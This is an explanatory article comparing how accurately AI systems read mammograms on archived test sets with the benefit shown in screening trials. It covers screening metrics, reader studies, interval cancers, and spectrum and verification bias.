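# AI in Breast Cancer Screening: Accuracy on Test Sets and Benefit in Clinical Trials

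## How breast screening works and how an AI reader is scored

Breast cancer screening is the regular X-ray examination of women who have no symptoms, so that doctors can find cancers while they are small and easier to treat. The X-ray image is called a mammogram. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (Bertolaccini, La Vecchia and colleagues, 2026) reports about 2.3 million new breast cancers among women worldwide in 2022 and 670,000 deaths. It also cites the main reason for screening, a conclusion by a working group of the International Agency for Research on Cancer that inviting women aged 50 to 69 for screening lowers their risk of dying of the disease by 23% on average.

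Radiologists read screening mammograms, most of which are normal. AI systems trained on past mammograms can now do this job in the narrow sense of scoring how suspicious a new one looks. Such systems matched or beat radiologists on archived images years before anyone knew whether using them would help the women screened. Benchmark accuracy is how well a system classifies a fixed set of cases whose answers are already known. Deployed benefit is how much people's outcomes change when a service uses the system in routine practice, compared with not using it. Breast screening is an unusually good place to study how well the first predicts the second, because researchers have now measured both.

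### One woman's path through a programme

A 58-year-old woman in Germany, for example, receives a letter inviting her to a screening unit. The European Commission Initiative on Breast Cancer's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* suggest that the letter include a fixed appointment. At the unit, a radiographer takes two images of each breast, one from above and one at an angle from the side. Two radiologists then read the images independently, a practice called double reading that is standard in most European programmes. If either radiologist finds something suspicious, both readers and at least one head radiologist review the case at a consensus conference. If they still find it suspicious, the unit recalls her for further tests such as ultrasound, extra X-ray views or magnetic resonance imaging. Some recalled women then have a biopsy, in which a doctor removes a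 sample of tissue for laboratory testing.

Each stage of screening involves far fewer women than the one before. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites, some with AI support and some without. Of every 1,000 women, about 118 had their scans discussed at a consensus conference, 42 came back for tests, 10 had a biopsy and 6 had cancer. The others wait for their next invitation. For women aged 50 to 69, the European guidelines suggest screening every two years rather than every three, while the British programme invites women aged 50 to 71 every three years.

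The human review after the two readings can bring the recall rate below that of either reader. In England this review is usually arbitration, which settles the cases where the readers disagree. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* covers 401,682 women in the English programme. At first screens, the first reader wanted to recall 9.6% of women and the second reader 8.9%, but the rate after arbitration was 7.5%. At later screens, the figures were 3.9%, 3.6% and 3.0%. A programme's recall rate therefore depends on both readers and the review that follows, so an AI system that fills one of these roles does not determine the rate by itself.

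In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), an independent panel that advises on preventive care, recommends screening every two years from age 40 to 74 in its *Final Recommendation Statement* (2024). American services recall roughly 10 to 12% of women per round, while organised European programmes generally aim for 3 to 7%, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. An AI system in Europe is therefore an alternative to a second trained reader, whereas in the United States it usually joins a radiologist who would otherwise work alone. A good result in one setting may not carry over to the other.

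### Counting the results

In an invented but realistic example, a programme screens 10,000 women and recalls 200 for further tests, which find cancer in 50. Over the next two years, 18 of the 9,800 women not recalled develop symptoms and are diagnosed with breast cancer. These are called interval cancers because they are diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
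|---|---|---|
| Recall rate | Women called back ÷ women screened | 200 ÷ 10,000 = 2% |
| Cancer detection rate | Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women screened | 5 per 1,000 |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) of recall | Recalled women with cancer ÷ all recalled women | 50 ÷ 200 = 25% |
| Interval cancer rate | Interval cancers per 1,000 women screened | 1.8 per 1,000 |
| Sensitivity | Screen-detected cancers ÷ (screen-detected + interval cancers) | 50 ÷ 68 = about 74% |
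| Specificity | Women without cancer and not recalled ÷ all women without cancer | 9,782 ÷ 9,932 = 98.5% |

These figures are close to those for women screened without AI in MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 participants. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women in that group, a sensitivity of 73.8% and a specificity of 98.5%. In an earlier analysis of the trial, tabulated in *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, the group's recall rate was 2.0% and its PPV was 24.8%.

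Cancer is so rare among screened women that plain percentage-correct is useless as a measure. A reader who recalled nobody would be right about 99.3% of the women in the example and would find no cancer. Rarity also drives the PPV. Give the example's readers a test set in which half the women have cancer, keep their sensitivity and specificity exactly as they were, and the PPV jumps from 25% to 98%. (In practice sensitivity and specificity shift too when the mix of easy and hard cases changes, an error known as spectrum bias.)

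Nobody can know a programme's sensitivity on the day of screening. The programme learns its recall rate within days or weeks, and its detection rate and PPV once the recalled women have had their tests. But sensitivity also depends on the number of interval cancers, and on the day of screening the 18 women with interval cancers look like the other 9,782 who went home with a normal result. In the Scottish study *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) screened their last participant in October 2023 and published in March 2026, but could not report the actual sensitivity of either the radiologists or the AI system because the three-year follow-up for interval cancers was not yet available.

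Measured sensitivity also depends on how long women are followed after screening. If the example's programme counted a third year and 12 more cancers appeared, its sensitivity would drop to 50 ÷ 80, or 62.5%, with no change in how the images were read. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, an evaluation of Google's system on 115,973 British mammograms with 39 months of follow-up, reports a sensitivity of only 43.7% for the first human reader. This is lower than the example's 74% partly because it measures one reader rather than a double-reading programme, and partly because the follow-up is longer. Sensitivities from different studies are hard to compare unless the follow-up periods match.

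Not every interval cancer is a reader's mistake. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed the screening images of 46 interval cancers and judged that 17% had been missed. In 41% they could see nothing even in hindsight, and the rest showed minimal signs. Some missed cancers, however, are never counted as misses. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system*, which covers just over a million mammograms, points out that a cancer overlooked in one round may cause no symptoms before the next and then be detected by screening at a later stage. The formula counts that cancer as a success for the later round.

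### Cancers that did not need finding

Detection rate and sensitivity both count every cancer found as a gain, but finding a cancer does not always help the woman. Lead time is how much earlier screening finds a cancer than it would otherwise have been found. If a mammogram reveals a tumour in 2026 that would have produced a lump in 2028, the lead time is two years. Those two years help only if treatment works better when started earlier. They also lengthen survival measured from diagnosis, even if the woman dies on the same date as she would have without screening.

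Screening also finds some cancers that would never have caused symptoms or death. This is called overdiagnosis, and it means the woman goes through treatment she did not need. The main concern is ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, some of which would never become invasive. DCIS made up 18.9% of the cancers in the German study. USPSTF states that nobody knows what proportion of the DCIS found at screening is overdiagnosed, and estimates of overdiagnosis for breast cancer as a whole depend heavily on the method used.

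Overdiagnosis can raise an AI system's measured sensitivity without helping any women. Suppose that, in the example above, new software leads the programme to find 60 cancers instead of 50, and all ten extra cancers are overdiagnosed. The number of interval cancers stays at 18, so sensitivity rises from 74% to 60 ÷ 78, or 77%, and the detection rate rises by a fifth, although ten women are worse off and none is better off. If the ten cancers would otherwise have been diagnosed within two years, the number of interval cancers would have fallen from 18 to 8. A fall in interval cancers is therefore much better evidence of benefit than a rise in detection.

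### Scores and operating points

An AI system outputs a score, which doesn't by itself determine whether a woman is recalled. Someone has to choose an operating point, the score above which the system flags a case. A lower operating point catches more cancers but also flags more healthy women.

Researchers often summarise a system's performance across all possible operating points with a single number, the AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the probability that the system gives a higher score to a randomly chosen woman with cancer than to a randomly chosen woman without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Researchers can also calculate an AUC for human readers who grade their suspicion. In *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening*, a study of everyday practice in the Netherlands, screening radiologists had an AUC of 0.91.

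The AUC is convenient for comparing systems, but it is a poor guide to what a programme should expect because it includes operating points that no programme would use. The trade-off that matters is the one near the programme's own operating point. The Dutch radiologists flagged 2.26% of women for recall. By the study's estimate, flagging 100 fewer women per 10,000 screened would miss 6.5 more cancers, while flagging up to 100 more would find only 2.9 more.

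Operating points also transfer poorly to new settings. When the researchers testing Google's system moved from archived mammograms to live feasibility runs at 12 British sites, the scores shifted and the threshold needed recalibrating.

### Where the software goes

A service that buys an AI system still has to decide where in the screening pathway to use it. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, grouped 13 studies of about a million examinations by where the AI was used, and the options differ a good deal.

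In the most common arrangement in the review by Sossavi and colleagues, AI software replaces the second reader, and humans settle any disagreements between the software and the radiologist. This saves many readings, but Sossavi and colleagues warn that it may simply shift the effort to arbitration. A simpler version skips arbitration and recalls every woman whom either the radiologist or the software flags.

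Triage uses the score to decide how many radiologists, if any, read an examination. In MASAI, the software graded each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those graded 1 to 9, and two read those graded 10. The software's marks were visible on the more suspicious images. In a Spanish trial of 31,301 women, *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), no radiologist read the examinations that the software classed as low risk, which were counted as normal. Two radiologists with AI support read the rest.

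The German sites used software that prompts the radiologist. The radiologist first reads the images without seeing whether the software has marked any area as suspicious. If the radiologist calls the examination normal but the software rates it highly suspicious, an alert outlines the area, and the radiologist must accept or reject the alert. The software also tags clearly unsuspicious examinations as "normal" in the worklist.

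In Scotland, the software served as an extra reader alongside the usual two. When it flagged a woman whom routine double reading had cleared, radiologists reviewed her images again. They did this for 1,345 of 10,889 women, recalled 55 of them and found 11 cancers.

In American services, a single radiologist reads each mammogram, mostly with the AI software's marks visible during the reading. PRISM, a large American trial, will randomly assign mammograms to be read by a radiologist with or without this help. Joann Elmore, who co-leads the trial, wants to know whether AI finds more cancers or "just flags more exams that ultimately turn out to be normal" (UCLA Health, *UCLA to lead $16 million national study on artificial intelligence*).

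How an AI reader is used can matter as much as the software itself. De Vries and colleagues evaluated 17 ways of using one AI product in the same group of women, most of them by simulation. The product's benchmark accuracy was the same in all 17, but its effect on workload was not. Using it as an extra reader increased the reading workload by 6%, while one triage design cut the workload by 44% and missed one cancer that routine double reading had found.

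Official advice on how to combine AI with human readers is not settled. The European Commission Initiative on Breast Cancer suggests double reading with AI support and suggests against single reading with AI support, both on evidence of very low certainty. An Italian panel adopted that advice but also suggested using AI to decide whether one or two people read each mammogram, as Bertolaccini and colleagues report. These suggestions are hard to reconcile, because this kind of triage gives many women only one human reader.

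### From accuracy to benefit

An AI reader that scores well can lengthen a woman's life only through a series of steps, any of which can fail. The software rates a cancer as highly suspicious, the rating changes a radiologist's decision, the service recalls the woman, tests confirm the diagnosis, treatment starts earlier than it would have, and the earlier treatment prevents her death from the disease.

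Even when the software's score is correct, it adds nothing if the radiologist overrules it or would have spotted the cancer anyway. The consensus conference may also dismiss the finding. Tests after recall miss some cancers too. *Comparisons of assessment pathways after abnormal mammography screening* puts their sensitivity at about 98% in Denmark and Norway and 95% in Spain. Archived images cannot show what these tests would have found in a woman whom only the software flagged, because she never had them. This missing information causes what researchers call verification bias.

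More accurate reading of mammograms would not fix late or incomplete treatment. In the United States, 84.5% of Black women report having had a mammogram in the previous two years, compared with 78% of women overall, yet Black women are about 40% more likely to die of breast cancer than White women. The USPSTF attributes part of this gap to more aggressive tumour types and part to delays and inadequate care after the mammogram.

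The last link, from earlier treatment to fewer deaths, is the hardest to observe. The 23% reduction comes from comparing an invitation to mammography with no invitation. The additional cancers an AI system finds may not save lives at the same rate when treated, since they may be slower-growing or overdiagnosed. Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025), in their *ESR Essentials* practice recommendations for the European Society of Breast Imaging, judged that AI seems to make screening more accurate and more efficient, but noted a lack of evidence that it improves long-term outcomes. They concluded that radiologists should remain free to overrule AI without having to explain why in the report.

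## Retrospective tests: reader studies and archived mammograms

The first evidence on AI readers came from mammograms already sitting in archives, and researchers used those archives in two ways.

In a reader study, researchers choose a few hundred archived examinations and ask radiologists and the AI system to interpret the same ones. They include a much higher proportion of cancers than is found in routine screening, because at six cancers per 1,000 women, a set of 240 routine mammograms would contain only one or two. The radiologists know they are in an experiment and that no woman's care depends on their answers. A typical study has five to 15 radiologists, although *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) drew on 1,258 readers from a British quality-assurance scheme.

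The alternative is a replay. Researchers run the software on every mammogram that a programme took over some period and compare the scores with the decisions radiologists made at the time. Nobody reads the images again. A cancer registry supplies the outcomes, including the interval cancers. A replay therefore has the natural mix of cases and the radiologists' real working performance. But the software's score still changes nothing, because the service recalled these women or sent them home years ago. (Some studies fall in between, keeping every cancer in an archive but only a sample of the healthy women.)

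### The early claims and a sceptical review

In 2019 Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues compared an AI system with 101 radiologists by reusing readings from nine earlier reader studies in the United States and six European countries. The studies covered 2,652 examinations, 653 of them with cancer, according to The ASCO Post. The system's AUC was 0.840 and the radiologists' average was 0.814, according to Radboudumc (2019), the Dutch university hospital that led the work. The confidence interval for the difference ran from -0.003 to 0.055, so the system was no worse than the average radiologist, but the study did not show that it was better. The system scored higher than 61.4% of the radiologists but never matched the best one.

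Google's system drew much more attention. McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues (2020), in *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening*, tested it on a representative British archive and on an American one enriched with cancers. Compared with the original radiologists, it reduced false positives by 5.7 percentage points and false negatives by 9.4 in the American data, and by 1.2 and 2.7 in the British data. The gains were much smaller in the British archive, which had a realistic mix of cases, though the two countries also differ in how they train and organise their readers. McKinney and colleagues also simulated double reading with the AI system as the second reader. Schiaffino and colleagues report that this cut the human second reader's workload by 88% and that accuracy was no worse.

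The UK National Screening Committee, which advises the British health service on screening, commissioned a review of whether such results justified using AI. *Use of artificial intelligence for image analysis in breast cancer screening programmes* (Freeman, Geppert and colleagues, 2021) found 12 studies of 131,822 women, none of them prospective. The results depended on study design. In all five small reader studies, which together included 1,086 women and 520 cancers, AI was more accurate than a single radiologist. Three larger studies compared AI with radiologists' original decisions for 79,910 women, and found that 34 of 36 AI systems were less accurate than one radiologist and all 36 were less accurate than two radiologists with consensus. The committee told the public in *More work to do before we know if AI is safe* (2021) that humans were still better at spotting possible cancers.

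The figure of 34 out of 36 is less damning than it sounds, because 31 of the systems were entries in a single competition, the DREAM challenge. Even so, the winning entry did worse than the first radiologist when tested on mammograms from 68,008 consecutive Swedish women. When the organisers set it to catch as many cancers as the radiologist, its specificity was 88%, compared with the radiologist's 96.7%. Among 10,000 women without cancer, that means 1,200 false alarms instead of 330.

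The two exceptions were Google's system and one of three commercial products that another Swedish study tested on 8,805 women. At the first radiologist's specificity, the commercial product had a sensitivity of 81.9%, compared with 77.4% for the radiologist and about 67% for the other two products. A hospital could therefore have bought a product that was better or much worse than a radiologist, and the study did not name the products.

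Google's result, the exception, also needs careful interpretation. The comparison that Freeman and colleagues accepted covered 3,097 American women, 22% of whom had cancer. The system's sensitivity was 56%, against 48% for the original radiologists, and its specificity was 84%, against 81%. Both of the radiologists' figures are below what radiologists achieve in American or European practice.

The review found problems with the methods of nearly all the studies it covered. Seven of the 12 studies followed women with negative screens for less than two years, which is too short to count all the missed cancers. Only one study fixed its operating point in advance, so the rest could choose one after seeing the scores, which a screening service cannot do.

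### Ahead in one design, level in the other

A larger meta-analysis, *Standalone AI for Breast Cancer Detection at Screening Digital Mammography* (Yoon, Strand, Baltzer and colleagues, 2023), later found the same difference between study designs. It pooled studies covering 1.1 million examinations. For standard digital mammography, it included six reader studies and seven historical cohort studies, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Digital mammography meta analysis suggests AI performs as well as radiologists*. In the reader studies, the pooled AUC was 0.87 for AI and 0.81 for radiologists. But Schiaffino and colleagues note that AI performed about as well as humans when it was compared with historical readings of consecutive women.

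AI outperforms radiologists when they are reading test sets, but not when it is compared with their ordinary work. Reader studies change both the cases and the reading conditions, and either change could give AI a lead it would not have in a clinic.

A high AUC does not show that an AI system is more accurate than radiologists. Schiaffino and colleagues describe a German retrospective study of more than a million mammograms in which an AI system reached an AUC of 0.95 but was less accurate than unaided radiologists. The system and radiologists together did better than radiologists alone when the system classified only the examinations for which its confidence was high and radiologists read the rest.

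The 2021 conclusion about accuracy is now dated. *Performance of artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening programmes* (2025), a review of 31 studies with more than two million examinations, concludes that AI working alone now matches radiologists' AUC and detects cancer at a similar rate in cohorts without enrichment. The criticism about follow-up still applies to several of the major studies, which had incomplete data on interval cancers.

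### Similar totals, different cancers

AI software and radiologists can be equally accurate and still find different cancers. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* covers 249,402 Danish screens and 2,033 cancers. When the software's threshold was set to match the first readers' specificity, it flagged 1,273 of the cancers and the first readers flagged 1,291. But the software flagged more of the interval cancers (117, versus 39 for the readers) and fewer of the screen-detected cancers (1,156 versus 1,252).

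Part of this pattern follows from the definitions. A cancer counts as screen-detected only if the human readers found it, so the software can at best match the readers' combined result on those cancers. Interval cancers are mostly ones that the readers passed as normal, so the software can hardly do worse on them. A fair comparison has to combine the two groups, and the first readers and the software then perform almost equally.

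*AI as an independent second reader* (van Winkel, Peters and colleagues, 2025), a Dutch retrospective study, followed women for longer, about four years. It tested Transpara 1.7, a commercial product from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, on 42,236 consecutive archived mammograms from 42,100 women. Of these mammograms, 580 were from women found to have cancer during that period: 291 had screen-detected cancers, 102 had interval cancers and 187 had cancers found later. The counts below come from Allegretto's *AI shows promise as second reader in breast cancer screening* and Hall's *Large Mammography Study Affirms Value of AI in Breast Cancer Detection* (2025), and some are calculated from percentages.

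| Who reads | Screen-detected cancers flagged (of 291) | Interval and later cancers flagged (of 289) | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 261 | 11 | 46.9% |
| Two radiologists with consensus | 291 | 9 | 51.7% |
| AI alone | 221 | 61 | 48.6% |
| One radiologist plus AI | 282 | 67 | 60.2% |

The sensitivities look low because of the long follow-up. Counting only interval cancers as missed, as programmes usually do, gives 291 ÷ 393, or 74%. Van Winkel and colleagues think the usual figure is too optimistic. They are partly right, but some of the 187 later cancers must have been too small to see at the time of the screen, or not yet there.

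AI alone would have missed 70 of the 291 cancers that the programme found, which is a strong argument against using it alone. Paired with one radiologist, it flagged 49 more cancers than two radiologists did, but with 2,112 recalls instead of 1,244, or about 18 extra recalls for each extra cancer. The pairing raised 1,763 false alarms and the two radiologists 944, although Hall calls their specificities of 95.8% and 97.7% comparable.

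Those false alarms also result from how the comparison was made. The two radiologists had settled their recalls by consensus, whereas the pairing with AI recalled everyone whom either the radiologist or the software flagged. A consensus conference would dismiss many of the extra false alarms, but also some of the 49 extra cancers, and a replay cannot show how many. Van Winkel and colleagues called for an effective way to resolve disagreements between radiologist and software.

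Of the 61 later cancers that the software flagged, 57 were invasive at diagnosis, compared with 194 of the 291 screen-detected cancers. Some difference is expected whoever read the mammogram, because cancers that escape screening tend to be invasive by the time they are found.

### A better version that found no more interval cancers

If software already matches radiologists, newer versions might be expected to surpass them. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* by running two versions of Transpara on the same 117,709 Norwegian examinations, which included 737 screen-detected and 200 interval cancers. Both versions score examinations from 1 to 10 and give about a tenth of them the top score.

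| | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All examinations with the top score | 10.1% | 10.7% |
| Screen-detected cancers with the top score | 87.1% | 93.5% |
| Interval cancers with the top score | 45.0% | 44.5% |
| AUC, screen-detected cancers only | 0.949 | 0.976 |
| AUC, both kinds of cancer | 0.908 | 0.928 |

In the last row, the new version's apparent improvement in finding cancer in general comes entirely from the screen-detected cases. An AUC for a mixed group is the average of the AUCs for its parts, weighted by the number of cancers in each. Solving 937 × 0.928 = 737 × 0.976 + 200 × *x* gives an AUC of about 0.75 for interval cancers under the new version. The same calculation for the old version gives about 0.76.

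Better detection of the cancers that human readers found may not carry over to the ones they missed. Screen-detected cancers showed some visible sign that led to recall, but an interval cancer may have left no trace on the earlier image, in which case no amount of training will help AI find it. Of the invasive interval cancers that scored below 10 in both versions, 52.5% were grade 3, the most abnormal-looking and usually fastest-growing kind, compared with 31% of those that scored 10 in both. Larsen and colleagues suspect that many of the low-scoring cancers showed nothing suspicious at the time of the screen.

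Training probably plays a part too. Software learns from images with known outcomes, and radiologists found most of the known cancers in screening archives (73% in the Danish data). More of the same data therefore trains the software to recognise what radiologists recognise. The Norwegian results fit this explanation, since the new version's scores were closer to the radiologists' decisions, including the wrong ones. It gave its top score to 31.4% of the women whom radiologists had recalled but who did not have cancer, up from 25.2%.

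The new version also changed which interval cancers received the top score, although the total was unchanged. It raised 23 to the top score and lowered 24 from it. Both radiologists had called 20 of those 24 normal, so a clinic that upgraded would have lost its only warning about them.

The value of the improvement on screen-detected cancers depends on how the software is used. It adds little when the software works alongside two radiologists who would have found those cancers anyway. It could matter a lot in triage, where fewer people read the mammograms with low scores. Of the 58 screen-detected cancers that the new version raised to the top score, 23 had looked suspicious to only one of the two radiologists.

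Larsen and colleagues wonder whether AI is nearing its limit on these images. Three other AI models tested on Norwegian screening data had AUCs between 0.921 and 0.928. Larsen and colleagues estimate that AI might identify between 33% and 44.5% of interval cancers. The lower figure is the share that both versions gave a score of 10, and the higher figure is the share that the new version gave that score.

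### Looking back at interval cancers

A high AI score does not mean that the cancer would have been detected, so several teams have run AI on the last negative screen of each woman with an interval cancer and asked radiologists what they could see on it.

*Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) re-examined screening mammograms from eastern Switzerland. The software, iCAD's ProFound AI, could process the images for 119 interval cancers; files from some older machines were incompatible. Three radiologists reviewed these cases mixed with 90 normal mammograms, without knowing where any cancer was. They would have sent 37 of the 119 women for further tests, but not the other 82.

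The software scores each mammogram from 0 to 100. It gave 50 or more to 51% of the 37 potentially missed cancers and to 13.4% of the other 82, which were invisible to human readers. In the manufacturer's reference group of women without cancer, 13.4% also score 50 or more. The result for the invisible cancers is therefore weak evidence for Subelack and colleagues' view that AI can pick up some cancers that humans cannot see.

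Flagging a potentially missed cancer would not always have helped either. In 15 of those 37 cases, the programme had already sent the woman for further tests after the original screen, and the tests had found no cancer.

The Swiss team did not know where in the breast each tumour later appeared, so it could not check whether the software had marked the right spot. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* reports that check for 46 interval cancers in Bergen, Norway. Tomosynthesis builds a layered picture of the breast from X-rays taken at several angles. The software was Transpara 2.1, which marks a location only when the examination scores 8 or higher.

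Based on its score alone, the software flagged 27 of the 46 cancers (59%). It marked the right place in 16 of them (35% of the 46) and the wrong place in 11 (24%). A radiologist who checks a wrong mark will probably find healthy tissue and dismiss the alert, although a recall might reveal the real tumour by chance. Radiologists may also dismiss a correct mark if there is little to see. The software correctly marked 10 cancers (22% of the 46) that the reviewers judged either missed or showing significant minimal signs. It correctly marked one of the 19 cancers that the reviewers could not see even in hindsight.

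The 35% figure comes from only 46 cases, so a larger series could easily give 25% or 45%, but other series have found similar results. The Bergen article cites a review by Bahl and colleagues in which a different product correctly located 33% of 224 interval cancers. It also cites a review by Lång and colleagues in which an earlier version of Transpara correctly located 83 of 143 missed or barely visible cancers, enough in principle to prevent 19% of all interval cancers.

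### What people expected from deployment

The most confident expectation was that AI could replace the second radiologist. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, which tested AI on past examinations of 275,900 women, found that double reading with AI was no worse than double reading by humans on recall, detection, sensitivity or specificity, with a workload 30% to 44.8% lower. In the Netherlands, Radboudumc's *AI also assesses Dutch mammograms better than radiologists* estimated the possible saving at several million euros a year.

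Triage could also reduce the number of mammograms radiologists read, but with a more visible risk of missing cancers. In the three studies that Freeman and colleagues highlight, software classified 53%, 45% and 50% of women as low risk, and these groups included 10%, 4% and 0%, respectively, of the cancers that radiologists had found.

People also expected fewer interval cancers. The Bergen article estimates that AI could help find 11% to 22% of them earlier. The Swiss programme has already added AI as a third reader and sends every woman who scores 55 or more to a consensus conference. Subelack and colleagues calculate that this would have brought another 12% of the interval cancers up for discussion. These figures are closer to upper limits than to forecasts, since an alert does not guarantee a diagnosis. Ritse Mann, who led the Dutch retrospective study, went further and told Allegretto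 that using AI to help reduce deaths from breast cancer is "a real possibility nowadays".

Freeman and colleagues expected false alarms to be a problem. They excluded simulations of AI working with radiologists from their review because they reasoned that radiologists' past decisions cannot show how they would behave when using the software. They wanted prospective studies with clear rules for stopping if specificity fell.

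## Why retrospective accuracy can differ from accuracy in use

Even a well-run retrospective test can overestimate or underestimate how well an AI system will perform in a clinic, depending on the sources of error.

### Easy cancers and hard cancers

A test's sensitivity is an average over the patients in a study, so it depends on who those patients are. In *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* (1978), Ransohoff and Feinstein argued that a test can appear better than it is unless the study includes a broad range of both sick and healthy people. Their examples were a blood test for cancer (carcinoembryonic antigen) and one for bacterial infection (nitro-blue tetrazolium), both of which had raised high hopes and then disappointed doctors.

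*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) illustrates the problem with an imaginary pregnancy test. The test appears very accurate in an antenatal clinic, where most women are either definitely pregnant or very unlikely to be. It is less accurate in the wider community, where some women are in the first days of pregnancy.

An AI system's measured sensitivity depends on how many of the cancers in the test set are easy to see. Suppose a system finds 95% of conspicuous cancers and 45% of subtle ones. If 90% of the cancers in a test set are conspicuous, its sensitivity is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. If only 70% are conspicuous, the same system's sensitivity is 80%.

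The mix of conspicuous and subtle cancers can also change which of two readers looks better. A radiologist who finds 90% of the conspicuous cancers and 60% of the subtle ones would score 87% on the first set and 81% on the second. The software scores three points higher than the radiologist on the first set and one point lower on the second.

The British evaluation of Google's system, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, gives an example of how much the mix matters.

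| Cancers | Number | Share the software flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Found at that screen | 876 | 91.3% |
| Interval cancers | 336 | 25.0% |
| Found at the next screen | 789 | 25.1% |
| All | 2,001 | 54.1% |

The software's sensitivity is therefore 91% or 54%, depending on which cancers the researchers count. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* compares six retrospective studies. Two counted only screen-detected cancers, and the other four also counted interval cancers, one with 12 months of follow-up and three with 24.

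Healthy women also differ in how likely they are to be wrongly flagged. *Effect of Benign Biopsy Findings on an Artificial Intelligence–Based Cancer Detector* reports that the software wrongly flagged 3.6% of healthy women who had never had a biopsy and 8.5% of those with an earlier biopsy that had found no cancer. Radiologists recalled 2.8% and 8.5% of these groups, respectively. A test set that leaves out women with such biopsies will understate how often both the software and radiologists raise false alarms in a clinic.

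Spectrum bias therefore makes measured accuracy too high when the test set consists of obvious cancers and unremarkable healthy breasts, and too low when the cases were chosen to be difficult.

### Rare disease and false alarms

Enriching a test set with cancers raises the positive predictive value (PPV). A system with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a PPV of 90% when half the women have cancer. In a screening programme with 6 cancers per 1,000 women, its PPV is only about 5%, because for every 10,000 women screened it flags 54 of the 60 with cancer and 994 of the 9,940 without.

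Studies that select people with and without a disease separately cannot measure a PPV, because the researchers decide how common the disease is in the sample, but some report one anyway. *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, 2013) describes a study of three warning signs for spinal abscess, a rare infection near the spinal cord. The study included two emergency patients with back pain but no abscess for every patient with an abscess, and it reported a PPV of 83%. If one in 100 emergency patients with back pain had an abscess, the same data would imply a PPV of about 9%.

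This error is the easiest to correct, because a screening programme knows roughly how many cancers to expect. But the correction works only if sensitivity and specificity are the same in the new setting, and they often aren't. In a hypothetical example from Usher-Smith and colleagues, a doctor reads two studies of the same test for bacterial infection. One compared hospital patients who had the infection with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, and found that sensitivity and specificity were both 97%. The other tested the general population and found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. In a practice where 10% of patients have the infection, the first study implies a PPV of 78% and the second a PPV of 50%, so a doctor who relied on the first study would be far too confident in a positive result, even after adjusting for prevalence.

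Because cancer is rare among screened women, a small drop in specificity also adds many false alarms relative to the number of cancers. With 6 cancers per 1,000 women, losing one percentage point of specificity adds 99 false alarms per 10,000 women screened, of whom only 60 have cancer. The evaluation of Google's system used a non-inferiority margin (the largest worsening, fixed in advance, that still counts as "no worse") of five percentage points. The first radiologists wrongly flagged 4.8% of women without cancer and the software flagged 5.7%, but the software could have raised twice as many false alarms as the radiologists and nearly passed.

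### Flags that nobody followed up

Verification bias arises in archives because women flagged only by the software never had further tests. Begg and McNeil (1988) listed incomplete verification among the main threats to studies of new radiology tests.

In the textbook version of the problem, researchers leave out patients who never had the definitive test. Kohn and colleagues cite a study of 1,366 children, all of whom had surgery for suspected appendicitis. Pain in the lower right abdomen appeared to have a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of only 5%. It looked useless as a sign of appendicitis because children without it rarely had surgery and so rarely entered the study.

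Studies that use mammography archives usually have a different error. Researchers keep the women who had no further tests in the study and count them as healthy unless they are later diagnosed with cancer. Suppose 80 of 10,000 women have a cancer that further tests could find on the day of screening. Radiologists find 50 of them. The software flags 42 of those 50 and 18 of the 30 that the radiologists miss. Over the next two years, 15 of the 30 missed cancers cause symptoms, including 9 of the 18 the software flagged. The other 15 remain undiagnosed when the study ends.

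| Cancers counted | Radiologists' sensitivity | Software's sensitivity | Correct AI flags counted as false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found at the screen | 50 ÷ 50 = 100% | 42 ÷ 50 = 84% | 18 |
| Also interval cancers | 50 ÷ 65 = 77% | 51 ÷ 65 = 78% | 9 |
| All that were present | 50 ÷ 80 = 62.5% | 60 ÷ 80 = 75% | 0 |

The software's true sensitivity is 12.5 percentage points higher than the radiologists'. A study that counted only screen-detected cancers would find it 16 points lower, and one that also counted interval cancers would find the two about equal. Both counts leave out some cancers, which inflates the radiologists' sensitivity more than the software's.

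The Danish study *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* acknowledges this bias towards human readers. Its additional analysis partly corrects for the bias by also counting cancers found at the next screen or later. But longer follow-up introduces another error, because it includes cancers that nobody could have found at the original screen.

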